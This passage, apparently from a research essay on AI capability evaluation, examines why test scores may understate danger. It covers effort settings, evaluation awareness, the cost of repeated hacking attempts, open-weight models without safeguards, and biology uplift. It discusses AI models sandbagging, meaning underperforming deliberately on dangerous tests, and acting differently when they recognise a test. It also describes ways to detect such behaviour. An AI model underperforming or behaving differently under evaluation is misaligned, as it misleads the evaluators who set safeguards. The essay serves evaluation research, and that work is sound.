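If the higher rate reflects greater awareness of being tested, raising effort may bring out more ability while making the model's behaviour less typical of everyday use. This matters more for tests of behaviour than of capability, because a high capability score still shows what a model can do even if it knew about the test. Apollo, which had only three days for its tests, judged that low rates of misbehaviour weren't substantial evidence about Astra's alignment when the model was so often aware of being tested. A low capability score is open to a similar doubt, since a model that recognises a test may underperform deliberately.

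The setting also makes a large difference. When OpenAI had Astra continue 54,218 real coding tasks from its staff, the model's reasoning showed awareness of an evaluation in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI warns that a model may also be careless because it wrongly believes it is in a toy environment. This falls somewhere between haste and sandbagging, because the model would spend less effort on a task that seemed not to matter but wouldn't be trying to hide what it could do. In a hacking test with a decoy server, much of Astra's reasoning about the test concerned whether the task was impossible by design. A model that concludes a task is impossible has a reason to stop early.

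### Separating haste from intent

An evaluator deciding on safeguards can often use the highest score that any method produces, without knowing why the model scored lower on other tests. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers fine-tune models to remove possible sandbagging, whether or not they can detect it. The reason for the lower scores matters afterwards, because a model that has hidden one ability may be hiding others. This table shows the results to expect under each explanation.

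| Test | Innocent haste | Deliberate low effort | Missing ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix effort high | Score rises | Score may rise or stay low | Score stays low |
| Compare tokens with matched harmless tasks | About the same | Fewer on dangerous tasks | About the same, or more on dangerous tasks |
| Fine-tune on correct demonstrations | Score rises | Score rises | Usually a small rise at most |

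Setting effort to high is a fair test only if the model then reasons more. Zhou and colleagues could force an open model to do so, but with most commercial models only the developer can, and an outside evaluator has to rely on token counts. A higher score proves that the earlier one was too low, but it doesn't show whether the model had underperformed deliberately, because a model that was holding back by answering quickly might stop doing so. If the score stays low, the model may lack the ability, or it may be reasoning at length and still giving wrong answers on purpose.

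For matched tasks, the evaluator could pair a question about a dangerous virus with one about the same procedure and a harmless virus, keeping the wording and length alike. Innocent haste depends on how hard a question looks, so both should get about the same amount of reasoning. Suppose the ratio of tokens within a pair typically varies by a factor of two, which is a standard deviation of about 0.7 in natural logarithms. For an 80% chance of detecting a 20% cut in tokens, the evaluator would need about

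n = 7.85 × 0.7² / (ln 0.8)² ≈ 77

pairs.

A model might use fewer tokens on the dangerous question for an innocent reason, since safety training may have taught it to keep answers on dangerous subjects short. Equal token counts wouldn't rule out sandbagging either, because a model that sandbags broadly, like Cedar, might hurry through both questions in a pair. A model can even do extra work while deliberately underperforming. Jang and colleagues' biology model used its search tool more often than honest models with similar scores. Presenting each pair both as an obvious test and as ordinary work would help. If the model reasoned less on the dangerous question only in the obvious test, that would be more suspicious, although a model that thought such tests didn't matter might do the same.

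Fine-tuning is the most dependable way to recover an ability, but it reveals little about why a model underperformed. Training on demonstrations with long, careful reasoning could teach a hasty model to reason more carefully, and it could also teach a sandbagging model to stop underperforming deliberately. Taylor and colleagues warn that demonstrations from another model may disrupt a reasoning model's own style, and short ones could teach it to hurry.

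An evaluator could learn more by training the model only on harmless tasks that need long reasoning, then testing it on the dangerous ones. If the model generally rushed, its scores should rise on both. Oak's hacking score didn't rise after training on other tasks, as one would expect from a model that sandbags on a single subject. But Cedar's hacking score rose by 17 points after training on one science question, so a rise on the dangerous tasks could mean either that the model was simply rushing or that it was sandbagging across many subjects.

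## What a determined attacker could obtain, and at what cost

How much a test understates the danger depends on who is attacking, because most people who might misuse a model can't fine-tune it. A casual user types into a chat product at its default settings. A paying user can raise the model's effort, reword a request and try again. A well-funded group can take an open-weight model, whose weights the developer has published, and run it on its own computers.

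| Attacker | Allocation gap | Budget gap | Tools, fine-tuning and retries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casual user | Stays open, unless the wording happens to prompt more thought | Stays open | A few retries by hand |
| Paying user | Mostly closes, though a model can still hurry at the top setting | Closes as far as money and account limits allow | Own software and many retries; fine-tuning only where the company sells it |
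| Group with an open-weight model | Closes, because the group can force longer reasoning | Closes as far as money and hardware allow | All of them |

A test at default effort shows fairly well what the casual user could obtain, provided the evaluator used the same product. It is less informative about the other two. The group can close the most gaps between a model's test performance and what it can do, but only for an open model, which may be weaker than the closed model under test.

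### The price of higher effort

Anthropic bills thinking as output, according to eesel's *Claude Opus 5 pricing in 2026*, so higher effort increases the number of tokens but not the price of each. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives that model's price as $40 per million output tokens. At that price, the model's thinking on the simple tasks in *Humanity's First Exam* costs an average of half a cent per task at low effort and 12 cents at the highest setting tested. Even 20,000 tokens of thinking would cost only 80 cents.

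A paying user or an evaluator can therefore close most of the allocation gap on a short question for less than a dollar. Running a test the size of ProtocolQA (108 questions) would cost about $86 at 20,000 tokens per question.

Higher effort can add little cost on longer tasks too, though it doesn't always improve results. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) had models investigate simulated security incidents, with 31 questions run three times each. Between GPT-5.5's standard setting and high effort, the cost rose from $56.42 to $64.57 and the score from 81.0% to 81.4%.

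### A hundred long attempts

AISI and Irregular raised the budgets on their hacking tasks, with a limit of 50 million tokens per run. AISI reports that its runs cost about $10 on average and less than $60 at most. The average is probably lower than the cost of using all 50 million tokens, because many runs would have ended early. AISI later estimated that a full run of 100 million tokens costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, which implies about $43 for 50 million.

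Long runs are this cheap because most of their tokens are repeats. At each step the model processes the record of its earlier steps again, and companies charge much less for text they have stored. Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million tokens of new input but $0.20 per million tokens of stored text. A hypothetical run of 50 million tokens, with 47.5 million stored, 2 million new and 0.5 million output, would cost $45.50.

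| Type of attempt | Cost of 100 attempts |
|---|---|
| AISI's hacking tasks, up to 50 million tokens each | About $1,000 at the average price, under $6,000 at the highest |
| Irregular's tasks, up to 1,000 turns each | Up to $2,000 on most hard tasks, nearly $10,000 on a few |
| The Last Ones with Claude Opus 4.6, 100 million tokens each | $8,500 |
| The same with GLM-5.2 | $4,600 |
| The same with DeepSeek V4-Pro | $119 |

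The last two figures are estimates from advertised prices.

Suppose an attack works on 3% of attempts, each attempt is independent, and the attacker can tell when one has worked. An evaluator who tried it five times would have an 86% chance of seeing no success. An attacker who made up to 100 attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding (1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰). If he stopped at the first success, he would make about 32 attempts on average, which would cost roughly $1,900 even at $60 each.

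The result depends heavily on the success rate. At 0.1%, a hundred attempts would produce a success only about 10% of the time. And if a model gets stuck at the same step on every attempt, as GLM-5.2 may have done after step 11 of The Last Ones, a hundred attempts are little more likely to succeed than one. That also makes DeepSeek V4-Pro less useful to an attacker, who could run it 71 times for the price of one Opus run. DeepSeek V4-Pro got less far through the network than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is older and weaker than either Opus model.

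Irregular proposes measuring whether an attack makes economic sense by its cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. In the example, this is $2,000 if every attempt costs $60. On difficult tasks, cost per success first falls as the budget per attempt grows, because more attempts succeed, and then rises as hopeless attempts run longer. An attacker with many possible targets would choose the budget with the lowest cost per success. An evaluator looking for the limit of a model's ability has to test larger budgets than that.

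These estimates are close to what working attacks cost in one study. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser, for roughly $1,000 each, by studying security fixes that the public had not yet received. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, the model needed no human input, and the web pages it made could read files from a visitor's computer. The same approach failed on Chrome.

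### Attempts that someone might notice

An attacker working on his own copy of a program can fail 99 times without consequences, but on a live network defenders may notice him. If each attempt has a 3% chance of success and a 5% chance of getting him locked out for good, his chance of ever succeeding is 3/(3 + 5), or about 38%, however much compute he buys.

*StealthBench* (2026) measured part of this cost by having three AI models judge whether hacking agents had worked stealthily. Counting only the stealthy successes raised the cost per success by a factor of 1.7 for GLM-5.2, to $0.54, and 1.8 for GPT-5.6 Sol, to $2.05, so just under 60% of each model's successes were stealthy. These costs are still small, but they leave out the main risk of a noisy attempt, which is that the defenders may fix the weakness.

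Success isn't always obvious in hacking either. noze's *GLM-5.3* describes a search for software flaws in which agents caused 759 crashes across 60 projects, and people eventually confirmed nine previously unknown flaws. noze stresses the ratio of 84 crashes per flaw, but only 35 of the crashes still occurred in the latest versions of the software. A computer can check for that, so an expert might have had to examine only about four crashes per flaw.

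### Six months behind, without safeguards

The well-funded group gives up some capability for the freedom of using an open-weight model. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, compared models on an index kept by the research group Epoch AI. The best open-weight model in October, GLM-5.3, scored 160. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, place it between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), while the leading closed models had reached 171. They warn that some scores come from only a few tests.

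In July, AISI estimated the gap at 4 to 7 months. This is closer to Epoch's estimate than it looks, because AISI compared release dates, while Epoch seems to have counted back from October, two months after GLM-5.3 first appeared. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that the gap had broadly held. Kimi, whose weights were released in November, matched a closed model from June on three new simulated networks. AISI had made little effort to get the best performance from the open models it tested in July, so the true gap may be somewhat smaller.

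A closed model's score roughly predicts the capabilities that anyone with enough hardware will be able to run about half a year later. If the score is too low, defenders will think they have more time to prepare than they do.

An open-weight model can already be more useful than a stronger closed one to someone without special access. Kassianik and colleagues also ran models on 39 public hacking challenges, three times each. Claude Fable 5 scored 0% because it refused all 117 attempts, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 9.4% because it refused 106. DeepSeek V4 Flash, a small open-weight model, refused none and solved 86.4%, at about 42 cents per attempt.

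### How much extra compute is worth to an attacker

People who think default-effort tests are misleading can point out that effort controls are public and cost little to use. Saxe writes in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that criminals with private models could direct teams of hacking agents through the stages of a break-in. At least one attack of roughly this kind has happened. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the security company Dream found open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government.

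Others doubt that more compute changes much. *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index* (Sanabria, 2026) argues that opportunistic attackers avoid extra work unless forced into it, and that flaws several years old still work for them. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) points out that the Firefox attack is only one step, because a criminal would still have to get people to visit the page. Lambert had written earlier that little seemed to have changed in the month after GLM-5.3's weights were released. He largely kept to that view after a wave of serious vulnerability disclosures in October, but said he was nervous about it.

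Sanabria's argument is a good reason to use low-effort results when estimating casual misuse, but it is stronger against a large budget gap than against a large allocation gap. Building software that keeps an agent working through 50 million tokens takes skill, whereas even a lazy attacker might take a second to move a slider.

Expertise is also becoming less of an obstacle. Turning a published fix into an attack used to depend on scarce specialists, but Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* reports that Claude Mythos Preview built eight working attacks from 18 Firefox fixes by itself. Attackers still need time and money to find targets, deliver the attack and avoid detection.

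Monitoring limits people who pay to use a model through a company's API, because a hundred long attacks leave extensive records and the company can close the account. It can't do this to a group running the model privately. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) says that GLM-5.3 came without meaningful safeguards. The paper was written for Anthropic, which competes with GLM's developer, but this claim fits AISI's experience with earlier open models, whose safeguards barely hindered its tests.

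Access controls are a reason to expect less harm from a closed model, but they shouldn't lower its capability score. If developers tested at low effort because they assumed the controls would work, they could later use the low score to justify weakening the controls, even though the score depended on them.

### Why biology is different

Unlike a hacker, someone following advice on a laboratory procedure may wait weeks to find out whether it was right. He could buy 100 long answers for a few dollars, but if each took three weeks to test, trying them one at a time would take almost six years.

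What he gains from many answers depends on how well he can check them. Let r be the chance that an answer is right, a the chance that his check accepts a right answer, and b the chance that it accepts a wrong one. The chance that an accepted answer is right is

ra / (ra + (1 − r)b).

If 30% of answers are right and the attacker's check accepts 80% of those, the chance that an accepted answer is right depends on b, the share of wrong answers the check also accepts. A hacker whose check never accepts a wrong answer can trust any answer that passes. For an expert who would accept 10% of the wrong answers, an accepted answer is right 77% of the time. For a novice who would accept 60% of them, it is right only 36% of the time, hardly better than the 30% from picking at random.

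Picking the most common answer from many attempts doesn't require the user to check any of them, but it fails whenever the most common answer is wrong. Retries are therefore a poor substitute for a good first answer when the user is a novice. The allocation gap should affect a novice more than a hacker, and a novice should gain less from a hundred attempts.

Asking another model to choose may not solve the problem. In *FUSE*, a framework for comparing dangerous capabilities (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), three experts and an AI judge rated how usable 50 answers to chemistry and biology questions would be for harm. The experts' average was 42 out of 100 and the judge's was 60. The judge's score was typically 32 points too high on answers that most experts considered safe, but only 2 points too high on those they considered unsafe, so it made poor answers look much closer to dangerous ones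 than they were. The judge was GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model, and a newer one might do better.

### The attacker written into a test

*FUSE* assumes an attacker who has a general scientific education and can query a commercial API without limit, but has no expertise in the field and no laboratory. Jin and colleagues tested 12 models against this attacker, measuring what each model knew, whether it kept refusing over a five-round conversation, and how usable its answers were when it complied.

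An attacker using an API gets nothing from an empty reply, so a filter that blocks the reply counts as a defence. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 99.6 out of 100 for defence, although 78.6% of its turns came back empty, and that is the right score for a user who sees only the empty replies. When Jin and colleagues gave zero to every conversation with no visible reply, the score fell to 23.7. This is a worst case for the model behind the filter. On conversations with no empty turns, the model scored 98.5.

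DeepSeek V4-Pro scored 73.3 on the same measure. That score applies to people who use DeepSeek's service, not to a group with its own copy of the model, since AISI says refusal training is often easy to undo for anyone who has the weights.

The choice of attacker also determines which parts of the elicitation gap the test can measure. *FUSE* leaves out long autonomous tasks, where the budget gap is largest. It reports one result per model rather than a range across effort settings, so it can't show an allocation gap either. Jin and colleagues call their estimate conservative because the prompts draw on expert-written material that a novice wouldn't have. But it is conservative only about the quality of the prompts, and doesn't account for the model thinking longer. To estimate what a paying expert could obtain, an evaluator would have to rerun the questions at high effort, collect several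 answers to each and have a specialist choose among them.
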